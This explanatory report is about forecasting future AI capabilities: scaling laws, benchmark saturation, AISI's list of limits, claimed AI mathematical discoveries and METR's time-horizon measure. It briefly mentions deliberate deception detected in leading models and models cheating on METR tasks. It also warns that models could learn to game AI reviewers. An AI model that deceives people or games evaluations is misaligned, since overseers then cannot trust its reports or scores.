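# How to reason about future AI capabilities when current systems are limited

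## The forecasting problem

AI capability forecasting means estimating what AI systems will be able to do in the future. Forecasters use tests of current systems, the rate at which test results have changed, and what researchers know about the causes of that change. Officials use these estimates to decide how early to write safety rules, and investors use them to decide how much to spend on data centres. Most of these AI systems are large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text and can then write prose and code, answer questions, and operate other software.

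Current AI systems have very uneven abilities, which researchers often call "jagged". *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of over 100 independent experts with evidence up to December 2025, gives typical examples. Leading systems perform at gold-medal level in mathematics competitions, yet they struggle to count the objects in an image or to recover from a basic error in a long piece of work. Two weaknesses matter especially to forecasters. One is in original insight, the ability to produce new and valuable ideas, including ideas about which problem to work on. The other is in autonomy, the ability to carry a task from goal to result without human help. A system strong in both could do research by itself, including research on better AI. The forecasting problem is what we can infer from these weaknesses about the systems of 2028 or 2030.

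We can infer very little about future capabilities from a current weakness alone. Suppose a task has 100 steps, all of which must succeed, and a system gets each step right 99% of the time. It completes the task in about 37% of attempts (0.99^100). If its error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.1%, it completes the task about 90% of the time, even though its accuracy per step has risen by less than one percentage point. On a task of 1,000 steps, its success rate falls back to about 37%. Someone who measured only whether whole tasks succeeded would see a serious limit disappear and then reappear on longer tasks.

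That calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the system never corrects one, but real systems sometimes do correct their mistakes. It also assumes that failures come from small errors. If a system fails because it cannot retain what it learned last week, a lower error rate will not help much. A poor score can reflect a weakness that the next round of training will remove or one that will persist as long as the current method is used. To tell which, a forecaster has to know something about how these systems acquire abilities.

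### How developers make a language model

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called "weights". In the first stage of training, pretraining, developers feed the network text and have it assign probabilities to the next word or word fragment (a "token"). An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly so that the token that came next would have received a higher probability. This process repeats over trillions of tokens. Whatever helps the network predict text accumulates in the weights, without anyone writing rules of grammar or facts of chemistry into the program. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pretraining uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

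Post-training turns the resulting text predictor into something useful. Developers train it further on worked examples and apply reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts and a reward signal strengthens whatever led to the good ones. The reward may come from people who rate the answers or from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct or code passes its tests. This kind of reinforcement learning has produced "reasoning systems", which write out intermediate steps before they answer and so use more computation on each question. Earlier gains in capability came largely from making models bigger, but since January 2025 a growing share has come from post-training and extra computation at the time of use.

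A model on its own only produces text. To make an agent, developers run the model in a loop with software called scaffolding, which gives it a goal and tools such as a web browser, a code editor and a file for notes. The model outputs an action, the scaffolding carries it out and returns the result as text, and the loop repeats until the task is done or the budget runs out. An agent's autonomy therefore depends on the scaffolding as well as the weights, and a failure may be due to clumsy scaffolding rather than the model. This is why forecasters define capability as what a system can do when somebody sets it up and prompts it well.

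### Compute, scaling laws and benchmarks

Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a system. Researchers count it in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations. They commonly estimate pretraining compute as six times the number of weights times the number of tokens, so a model with 100 billion weights trained on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

Compute interests forecasters because prediction error falls in a regular way as it grows. A scaling law is a fitted formula for that regularity. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, used the form

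L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the average prediction error (the "loss"), N the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. E is a floor that no model gets below, since text is partly unpredictable, and the researchers estimated the other constants from many training runs. Both exponents came out near 0.3. With an exponent of 0.3, ten times as much data cuts the data term roughly in half, and a hundred times as much cuts it to a quarter. Steady improvement thus requires inputs that keep multiplying, which is the reason why forecasters pay so much attention to budgets and chip supply.

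But few people care about the loss itself. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), an early research agenda for the field, noted that loss may change smoothly with compute, but that researchers poorly understood what a given loss implied for performance on future tasks, and that results on individual tasks often changed unevenly. Some abilities seemed to appear suddenly in larger models.

For abilities that people do care about, researchers use benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that make systems comparable. But in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best systems score near the maximum and the test can no longer register improvement. Test questions also leak into training data,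 which inflates scores. Systems also tend to do better on tests than in practical use, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evaluation gap". Forecasters therefore have a smooth law for a quantity of little direct interest, but only rough measurements, which soon become outdated, of the abilities that interest them.

### The limits that AISI recorded in 2025

The most direct attempt to list what current systems lack comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI. For *Understanding AI Trajectories*, Heitmann, Hinrichsen and colleagues reviewed the literature, interviewed experts inside and outside the institute, and held a workshop with AISI's research unit. They compared current systems with one that could automate most cognitive labour, using the common term artificial general intelligence (AGI) as shorthand for it. They concluded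 that, as of September 2025, no system came close enough for large-scale automation. They grouped the shortcomings into weak performance on certain types of task, insufficient reliability, insufficient adaptability and a low capacity for original insight, and chose eight indicators to track progress. AISI's own summary, *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, describes the limits under six headings.

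| Limit | Position in September 2025 | What would indicate progress |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that are hard to verify | Expert level in parts of mathematics and coding; weaker where results take years to show or depend on taste | Wins in contests with human judges, such as essay prizes |
| Tasks that take people a long time | People kept the advantage on tasks of more than a few hours | Longer tasks completed on benchmarks; signs of deliberate effort to stay on task |
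| Complex environments | A Claude model in charge of a vending machine failed to turn a profit | Better results in field tests outside controlled settings |
| Reliability | Confident false statements; small errors that compound over many steps | Higher scores on tests of long serial reasoning and of false statements |
| Adaptability | No natural mechanism for learning on the job after release | Models that update their own weights in real applications, beyond laboratory demonstrations |
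| Original insight | AI-written papers mostly recycled existing ideas or pursued uninteresting hypotheses | More AI-generated hypotheses that survive testing; papers in top-tier journals |

The limits are connected, and the first row partly explains the last. Where a computer can check an answer, developers can easily generate a reliable reward signal and train models on it. Nobody has an equally easy way to check whether a business strategy was sound or a research question was worth asking. The consequences of a strategic decision may take years to appear and are then hard to attribute to it. Progress is therefore likely to be fastest in mathematics and code, and progress in other kinds of work is likely to depend heavily on whether developers find usable checks for them.

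AISI points out that a system can be unreliable without lacking ability, because its false statements may come from training that rewards confident claims, or even from deliberate deception, which researchers have detected in several leading models. A forecaster who treats every wrong answer as proof of inability will therefore overstate the system's limits.

AISI largely interviewed experts who think that further scaling of language models will be enough to reach AGI, because it wanted to analyse barriers to AGI in the relatively near future. Other experts think that AGI will take a fundamental change of method, and AISI warns that its results do not represent the full range of expert opinion. This has little effect on the evidence from observed failures, such as the vending machine's lost profit, because those failures did not depend on who was interviewed. It matters more for the choice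 of indicators and for opinions about remedies. People who expect scaling to suffice will tend to name obstacles that scaling could plausibly remove, and a barrier that only the sceptics believe in may have no indicator. Heitmann and colleagues attribute much of the progress so far to more compute, but they are uncertain how much of the remaining progress will need new research ideas.

Part of the list can be checked against *A Definition of AGI* (2025), which starts from a psychological theory of human cognition, divides general intelligence into ten domains and scores AI systems on each. GPT-4 reaches 27% of the level of a well-educated adult on this measure, and GPT-5 reaches 57%. The remaining barriers it lists include false statements and the lack of continual learning, the ability to go on learning after release. At least these two limits, then, do not depend on AISI's choice of interviewees.

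Some of the rest is now out of date. AISI said that humans had the advantage on tasks longer than a few hours, and cited a seven-month doubling in the length of software tasks that systems complete. Sarma and colleagues report that by December 2025 the evaluation organisation METR had estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks of nearly five hours half of the time, which was above the trend. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* shows similar progress in the institute's own tests, with models completing apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks 50% of the time on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024.

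The weaknesses had not disappeared by the second half of 2026. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a review from July, finds that people retain a real advantage in long coherent work at high reliability and in genuine novelty, but that this advantage has been shrinking benchmark by benchmark. Some of the review's evidence is older, however. Its success rate of roughly 30% for the best agents in a simulated software company comes from a 2024 paper. Because systems are changing so quickly, the date of a test matters more than the date of the review that cites it.

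*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), published in October, tested 15 leading models on 77 tasks in 13 domains, all of which an agent performs by typing commands into a computer. Many runs kept improving over long periods without fully passing, and a large part of the total cost went into the final hour of runs that ended unsolved. The researchers found that the main difficulty was sustaining productive work, preserving progress and turning partial solutions into finished ones. The partial credit is the valuable part for forecasters, because a pass-or-fail count gives the same score to a system that completes nine tenths of a job and one that never gets started, though the first is probably much closer to success.

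### What, when, and what follows

Arguments about future AI often conflate three questions: what systems will be able to do, when, and what the consequences will be. Evidence about one may be of almost no help in answering another.

Whether AI systems could gain a capability is a separate question from when they will. Someone may be fairly confident that a system built with roughly present methods could plan and finish a month-long research project, yet have no idea whether such a system is two years away or fifteen. A forecast of timing needs a threshold that an outsider could check, a required success rate, and some estimate of how fast the inputs will grow. It also has to specify who has access to the system, because a developer may have a working system for some time before anyone else can use it.

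A capability may affect society long after it first exists. Sarma and colleagues, who used language models to draft their text and then checked and revised it, separate the first existence of a capability from its wide deployment, and both from measurable effects on society. In their example, a computer scientist predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist predicts no major effect on employment until 2045, and both could be right. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. That precedent may be a poor guide to software, which companies can distribute almost immediately. ChatGPT, for example, reached 100 million users within two months.

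AI's effects can also grow when its capabilities do not. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) considers a future in which the most advanced systems stop improving. Cheaper hardware and more efficient software could still make today's abilities available almost everywhere, and the economic effects would keep growing. Security risks can arise well before wide adoption, since a dangerous ability may do harm while only a few people have access to it. A labour ministry can therefore reasonably wait for employment data, but a body concerned with cyberattacks has to monitor the capability itself.

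### The order of work

A careful forecaster first measures the limit, preferably with a test that gives credit for partial progress, then repeats the measurement and extrapolates the trend to get a first estimate of when systems will cross a given threshold. The trend will continue only as long as its causes do, so the forecaster also checks those causes, which include money, chips, electricity, data and research ideas. *From AGI to ASI* identifies the scaling of models and data as the main driver of the past decade's progress, and says it is unclear how long exponential growth can continue.

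Forecasters can't extrapolate some abilities, because every system so far scores zero or because no one has a good test. For these, they need to consider what the task requires and whether present methods could supply it. They then compare their own estimate with the views of experts and forecasting panels. Making the estimate first leaves them less likely just to adopt the median. Finally, they assign probabilities to a range of outcomes, such as the four scenarios, from stagnation to acceleration, that the OECD prepared for *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Other people can later check whether the events given a 70% chance happened about 70% of the time.

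## Measuring how creative current systems are

Most of the experts AISI interviewed in 2025 named the failure to produce original scientific insights as a major shortcoming of AI systems. A year later, OpenAI published hundreds of manuscripts with claimed solutions to open problems in mathematics, some of which had been open for decades. Whether those manuscripts refute the experts depends on what "original" means. The statement that AI is not creative is too vague to test, so a forecaster has to replace it with a claim that some possible result would contradict.

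Researchers commonly define creativity as novelty plus value, which excludes both a random string of letters, because it is worthless, and a well-known proof of Pythagoras' theorem, because it is not new. In *The Creative Mind* (1990), the philosopher Margaret Boden added that an idea can be new to the person who has it without being new to the world. A student who works out a known proof unaided has done something creative, but has not added to mathematics.

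Boden also described three ways of arriving at a new idea. Combining means joining familiar ideas that nobody had put together before. Exploring means searching within an accepted set of rules or methods, as when a mathematician looks for a proof using the standard tools of number theory. Transforming means changing the rules themselves, so that people can think of things the old rules excluded. Mathematicians did this in the nineteenth century, when they gave up Euclid's assumption about parallel lines and developed new geometries.

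Exploring is the easiest of these to test, because we can pose a question and see whether a system answers it. Crediting a system with a new combination requires searching the literature for earlier versions. Transformation may take years to recognise, since the best evidence for it is that other people adopt the new concepts. A testable version of the sceptic's claim might therefore be that a given system, working alone with $300 of computation, will not solve an unsolved problem that specialists consider important.

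### Questions to ask of a claimed discovery

People can easily mistake a known result for a new one. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the model had found the solutions in existing papers. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that catalogues Erdős's problems, explained that "open" on his site meant only that he knew of no solution. GPT-5 had been useful for searching scattered literature, but it had produced no new mathematics.

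A forecaster should also ask who checked the result and what they checked. Mathematicians increasingly use Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step of a proof. A successful check removes the need to trust the model's reasoning. But as SiliconANGLE (2026) pointed out, a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the original problem, and to judge whether the result matters.

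The other questions are about how much of the achievement is the system's own. Whoever chose the problem may have supplied a good part of the insight. People may also have suggested a method, repaired the argument or picked the best of many outputs. Without a count of failed attempts, an outsider can't tell a system that usually succeeds from one that succeeds once in a thousand tries.

OpenAI's August 2026 announcement, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, presents ten results that the company selected itself. OpenAI put the total cost of the tokens needed to find them at roughly $2,000, in a passage that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. People then used the same model to prepare the manuscripts. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noticed that OpenAI did not say how many problems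 it had spent money on without getting a solution.

### Sixty-eight open problems with a fixed budget

In *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the research organisation Epoch AI introduces a benchmark that settles most of these questions in advance. From 652 unsolved problems on his site, Bloom chose 68 that he considered both significant and difficult. Each model gets one attempt per problem, with $300 and 72 hours of working time, and has to deliver a proof or disproof in Lean. It can use mathematical software and an offline library of papers, but not the internet. No solution to any of the problems was known in August 2026, so a model whose training data ended earlier could not have memorised one.

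Epoch AI tested five models on the 68 problems. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and the other four, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, solved none. Epoch AI then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different agent set-ups. These attempts do not count towards the score, but they raised the number of problems Astra had solved at least once to five.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
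|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The cheapest solutions to the five problems, one for each, cost about $1,600 in total. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or some $44,000 per problem solved. Someone who saw only the successes would underestimate the cost by a factor of nearly 140. This is why OpenAI's figure of $2,000 for ten results is little help in judging how often the model succeeds, though the comparison doesn't show that the figure conceals failures on the same scale.

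The failures may also understate Astra's ability. It made 172 unsuccessful attempts on the remaining problems, usually two to five on each. If it had a 10% chance of solving a given problem per attempt, it would fail five times in a row 59% of the time. Having to write the proof in Lean also makes the test harder. When an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture in 2026, its argument was 18 pages long, but the later Lean version was 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to derive a deep result that Lean's library lacked. A model could find a correct argument and run out of money before formalising it.

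Epoch AI's benchmark page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October, many of them in a single release by OpenAI that month. Bloom had estimated that AI systems had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre. A quarter of the problems on his list, which he had chosen for their difficulty, were therefore solved in about two months. The 3% score measured what one model could do in one set-up at one price, and treating it in September as a limit on AI mathematics would have proved wrong by the end of October.

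### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. Mowshowitz, in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), reports that most came from a single prompt and took an average of about three hours of computation. Humans therefore seem to have helped little with the proofs. But International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI did not publish the prompts, so outsiders cannot check how much guidance they contained.

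OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. It published only the results it judged significant enough, and some of those may be wrong, so dividing 372 by 4,000 to get 9% does not give a reliable success rate. OpenAI also has not said which problems the model failed to solve, though Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, has asked it to publish them. Bloom's list partly makes up for this, because he finalized it before the release and OpenAI had no say in which problems it included.

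Errors appeared within a day. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reported that OpenAI revised 14 manuscripts and withdrew three others, because one had a sign error and the other two depended on it. OpenAI said its own audit had found the problems, but other accounts credit outside experts. Few of the 722 manuscripts have had a close reading by specialists, so the small number of withdrawals is weak evidence that the rest are correct. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London went through 30 in his own area of number theory and thought only seven were noteworthy, and only one had a formal verification.

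At first, 127 of the 372 solved problems came with Lean code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). By late November, about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to repository figures cited in Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Sutherland expects most of the results to prove correct or repairable, but expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. That seems a reasonable working assumption for the results that no computer has checked.

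Even a Lean proof can leave doubt about what somebody has proved. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion and carries a $1 million prize. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge later showed that the Lean code did not correspond to the argument in the accompanying paper. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen believes that the code contains a valid solution, but a different one from the paper's.

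The dispute over Yang-Mills theory, a framework in particle physics, is more serious. OpenAI said in late October that it had proved that the theory exists mathematically, which is part of another prize problem. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Peter Woit of Columbia University objects that the official problem statement explicitly excludes the weak kind of existence proof OpenAI produced, unless the solver also proves further properties of the theory. On his account, the theorem the computer verified is true but weaker than the one OpenAI announced.

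Nobody outside OpenAI knows who chose all the problems. Several mathematicians told *Scientific American* that some of the questions were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at the company had thought of them, and suspected the model had posed them itself. OpenAI did not answer the magazine's question about this. It matters to forecasters because a model that can find worthwhile questions as well as answer them would have an ability that Bloom's 68 problems do not test.

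Mathematicians also disagree about the value of the results. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that the result on the Riemann hypothesis would bring a human author an instant Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts "AI garbage" that he would probably have deleted if a stranger had emailed them. Both can be right, since a badly written paper may contain an important theorem. But mathematicians value a proof partly for the methods and questions that others can use, and 28 Fields medallists had warned in September that AI companies were closing lines of inquiry without producing that kind of understanding.

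This evidence contradicts the strong form of the sceptical claim, that AI systems cannot produce new and valuable mathematics. Astra solved problems on Bloom's list that nobody had solved before, and its solutions passed an independent checker. Most of the verified work looks like exploration in Boden's sense, although a mathematician quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* credited the model behind the unit-distance result with original ideas. Whether any of this work transforms a field will depend on what mathematicians do with it.

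### When people had a head start

Credit is harder to assign when the people involved had already done part of the work. Suppose a company says its model helped discover a new enzyme system, and a group of biologists then says they had studied the system for years and had shared their findings with the model. If the biologists are right, the biology may be just as sound, but much of the novelty came from people. A forecaster would need a record of what the researchers told the model, and when, before counting the case as evidence of machine insight.

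Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on the Navier-Stokes problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this. Epoch AI's design avoids such disputes because its agents work offline on problems that nobody had solved.

### Research without a set answer

Unlike most research questions, an Erdős problem is stated precisely, and a solver knows when it has finished. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model that works on tables of data is given an unfamiliar kind of data. The agent had six days for each question, with $3,000 for its own running costs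 and separate credit for experiments. Researchers who had spent months on the same questions for the original papers then graded the results as conference reviewers.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, with only logistical help from people. The reviewers still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

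The reviewers found the agents' early hypotheses reasonable and close to their own first approaches. But the agents tested these hypotheses on small or artificial datasets, discarded them quickly and settled for something duller. In the personas project, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but committed to a method after five. In the other project, the agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours and never changed course in the more than 100 hours that remained. AI reviewers repeatedly told the agents that their drafts were not good enough and pointed out many of the faults that the human experts later identified. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and left more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

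Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at runaway speed. But the papers' quality was not borderline, and a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's agent software reproduced nearly all the failures. The result is good evidence of how agents failed in mid-2026, but much weaker evidence of how often they would fail on other questions. Several stronger models have appeared since.

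The co-authors also did not agree on whether to call the problem a lack of creativity. Some thought it was poor judgement or an inability to let go of an early conclusion. A description of the behaviour is more useful for forecasting than the label, because a later experiment can check whether agents still abandon good ideas after weak tests.

AISI listed papers in top-tier journals as a sign of progress. Blind peer review seems a more neutral test, but a developer can submit many AI-written papers and mention only the ones accepted. Reviewers are also inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and Kirgis and colleagues note that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review had been repeated. The AI Scientist-v2 project did disclose how many manuscripts it submitted. It sent three to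 a conference workshop in 2025, and one scored above the acceptance threshold.

### Ideas and fiction

Two experiments with many more participants suggest that AI research ideas look better before anyone tries them. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto recruited over 100 language-processing researchers to write ideas and to judge ideas without knowing their source. The judges rated the AI-generated ideas as more novel than the human ones. For *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), the same team had 43 researchers each spend over 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea, from either a person or a model, and write a short paper about it. Blind reviewers scored the papers. Scores fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ones, on both novelty and effectiveness, and the AI ideas lost their earlier advantage. The models were older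 than those in the study by Kirgis and colleagues, but the pattern is similar.

In the 2024 experiment, the team also had a model generate 4,000 ideas on a topic, and only about 200 were distinct. Scores for single ideas don't measure this repetition, because each idea can seem fresh to a reader even when the system keeps returning to the same few.

For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues asked 25 language models for a metaphor about time and collected 50 answers from each. Nearly all the answers described time as either a river or a weaver. Sampling the same model again or switching to another company's model added much less variety than one would expect. A test of creative writing should therefore compare many outputs with one another as well as rate each for quality.

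The quality of a model's writing depends heavily on how people set the model up. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (2025), Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon asked trained writers and AI models to imitate the styles of 50 award-winning authors in passages of up to 450 words. Expert readers, who did not know which passages were which, strongly preferred the human ones when the models were only prompted. They preferred the AI passages after the researchers trained a model further on each author's complete works. Imitating a style is exploration at most, so the study provides little evidence about whether a model could create a new style. But it shows that testing a system with prompts alone can understate how well it can write.

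### Why checkable answers came first

The contrast between proofs and open-ended research fits the explanation that AI progresses first where a computer can check the answer. Suppose a model solves a kind of problem once in 100 attempts. If it tries 300 times, it will get at least one correct solution about 95% of the time. An automatic checker can find that solution, whereas without one somebody has to read through 300 plausible arguments. Developers can then use the checker's results to reward rare successes in training, so that the next version of the model succeeds more often.

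In Kirgis and colleagues' study, the difference appeared within single projects. The agents were good at getting code to run, since they could see when it crashed. They were bad at recognizing when a dataset was too narrow to support a conclusion, because the computing environment gave them no feedback about that.

Models also appear to succeed where no machine checks their work. More than half of the main results in OpenAI's October release had no Lean proof, and Sutherland still expects most of the release to hold up. OpenAI noted in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review for an earlier set of research-level problems. If the unchecked proofs turn out to be mostly sound, then skills that models learned on checkable problems carry over to arguments that nobody can check automatically, at least within mathematics.

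Mathematics has other advantages that could account for part of the progress. Its problems have exact statements, it needs no laboratory, and AI companies have spent heavily on it because a famous solution is good publicity. Current evidence does not show how much each of these causes contributed. Fiction also needs no laboratory, but it has no automatic checker, and the study of literary styles still found a large improvement from examples alone. Good examples can evidently replace a checker in part when the aim is to match something that already exists. They are less obviously useful for choosing a research question nobody has asked.

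AI systems that judge research may be able to substitute for the checker. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, AI reviewing tools mostly rejected the weak drafts, and the researchers point out that a reliable judge of research quality could drive quick progress through reinforcement learning. They could not tell whether these tools were reliable, because both papers were bad and a tool that rejects everything would have done just as well. Testing reliability would require giving AI reviewers a mix of strong and weak unpublished papers and comparing their verdicts with those of experts. It would also require checking that the verdicts stay accurate once models train against them, since a model may learn to score well without doing better research. If AI reviewers passed both tests, a forecaster would have good reason to expect faster progress in open-ended research, possibly before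 any agent had produced a paper that experts would accept.

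## Measuring how long systems can work alone

The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested worked for days with only logistical help, and reviewers still rejected the papers the agents wrote. The time an agent spends running is therefore a poor measure of its autonomy. A slow agent can spend all day on something trivial, and a fast one may finish in ten minutes what would take a programmer an afternoon. METR avoids this problem by measuring how long each task takes a person.

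A system's 50% time horizon is the length of task it has an even chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) and put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes. It has since become one of the most widely used measures in AI forecasting, largely because horizons have grown at a fairly steady exponential rate. People often mistake the horizon for the length of time an agent can work unsupervised.

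### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR begins with tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with written instructions and an automatic scorer. Time Horizon 1.1, the version METR (2026) released in January, has 228 tasks, which take people from a second to more than 20 hours. Each task must be one coherent piece of work. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one.

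METR then pays professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they can. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a results page that METR updates, these professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average. But they start each task without background knowledge of the project, so their times resemble those of a new employee. METR estimates a task's length as the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. If one engineer needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long, whereas the ordinary average would be two and a half.

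Next, METR connects the AI model to tools and scaffolding, fixes avoidable faults on a separate set of practice tasks, and runs it on every test task several times, usually six to eight. Each run counts as a pass or a fail. Reviewers also look for runs in which the model cheated. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results:

log(p/(1 − p)) = a − b·log2(t)

Here t is the length of a task in minutes and p is the probability that the system completes it. The fraction p/(1 − p) is the odds of success, and its natural logarithm is the "log-odds". The constant a reflects the system's general ability, and b measures how quickly its chances fall as tasks get longer. Since log2(t) rises by one whenever t doubles, each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds by b.

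To find a horizon, we choose a success rate and solve for t:

log2(t) = (a − log(p/(1 − p)))/b

At 50%, the odds are 1 and their logarithm is zero, so the horizon is 2^(a/b) minutes. At 80%, the odds are 4 and their logarithm is about 1.39, which gives a shorter horizon.

### From 50% to 99%

On METR's older collection of 170 tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. The 50% horizon is about 3.42 doublings longer than the 80% horizon. The log-odds of success fall by 1.39 between 80% and 50%, so the slope b is 1.39/3.42, or about 0.41. Each doubling of task length therefore cut the model's odds of success by about a third. The same curve gives the horizon for any other success rate.

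| Required success rate | Odds of success | Horizon on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 289 minutes |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 27 minutes |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 7 minutes |
| 95% | 19 to 1 | 2 minutes |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 7 seconds |

The seven-second figure depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve, so it should not be quoted as a measurement. Suppose instead that the model had a constant chance of making a fatal error in each minute of work, as in the 100-step task at the start of this report. A 50% horizon of 289 minutes would then imply a 99% horizon of about four minutes, nearly 40 times as long as seven seconds. That assumption fits METR's estimates poorly, since it predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but the comparison shows how much two simple curves can differ at high reliability.

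METR does not publish 99% horizons. In a January 2026 note for METR, Kwa estimates that measuring them would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, which is more than its whole current collection. The tasks would also need to be almost faultless. If 2% of them had broken scorers, no system could score above 98%, and every system would have a 99% horizon of zero.

Even the 80% figure is less reliable than it looks, because METR derives it from the same two constants as the 50% figure. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks. Under the formula, such failures are almost impossible, so fitting it to them flattens the whole curve. Alexander Barry demonstrated this in a March 2026 note for METR by changing every Claude Opus 4.6 result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. The model's 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours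 to 9, even though its results were now strictly better.

This matters when comparing two models. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's horizons for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. Claude Opus 4.5 therefore had twice GPT-5's horizon at 50% but almost the same horizon at 80%. These figures can't show whether Opus 4.5 improved mostly on long tasks without becoming more dependable on short ones, because better results on long tasks can themselves flatten the curve and lower the 80% horizon.

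How much reliability an agent needs depends on how easily someone can check its work. Suppose an agent completes a two-hour task half the time, and a person does the task from scratch whenever the agent fails. If checking takes 20 minutes, the person spends 80 minutes on average and saves 40. If checking takes 75 minutes, the average is 135 minutes, which is 15 minutes longer than doing the task without the agent. Kwa notes that some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, because mistakes are damaging and hard to spot.

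### What an even chance means

A 50% horizon of two hours could mean that a system always solves half of all two-hour tasks and never solves the rest, or that it solves each of them half the time. METR found that GPT-5 fell between these two cases. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

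In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found the same pattern across METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. If a system's runs on a task were independent and succeeded at the rates on the fitted curve, about 60% of the sets of runs would be all passes or all failures, but 83% were. Running an agent again after a failure therefore helps less than a 50% success rate suggests. People who learn which tasks an agent handles well could also use it on those tasks with far more confidence than its average score would justify.

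Nguyen and Fithian's main result is about the scale itself. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. The statisticians replaced that straight line with a flexible curve, which they estimated from all 26 systems together:

log(p/(1 − p)) = a − b·f(log2(t))

The function f, which converts human time into difficulty for AI, is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A 20-minute task in METR's collection is only slightly harder for AI systems than a 5-minute one. Improving from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than improving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases and look the same size on METR's chart.

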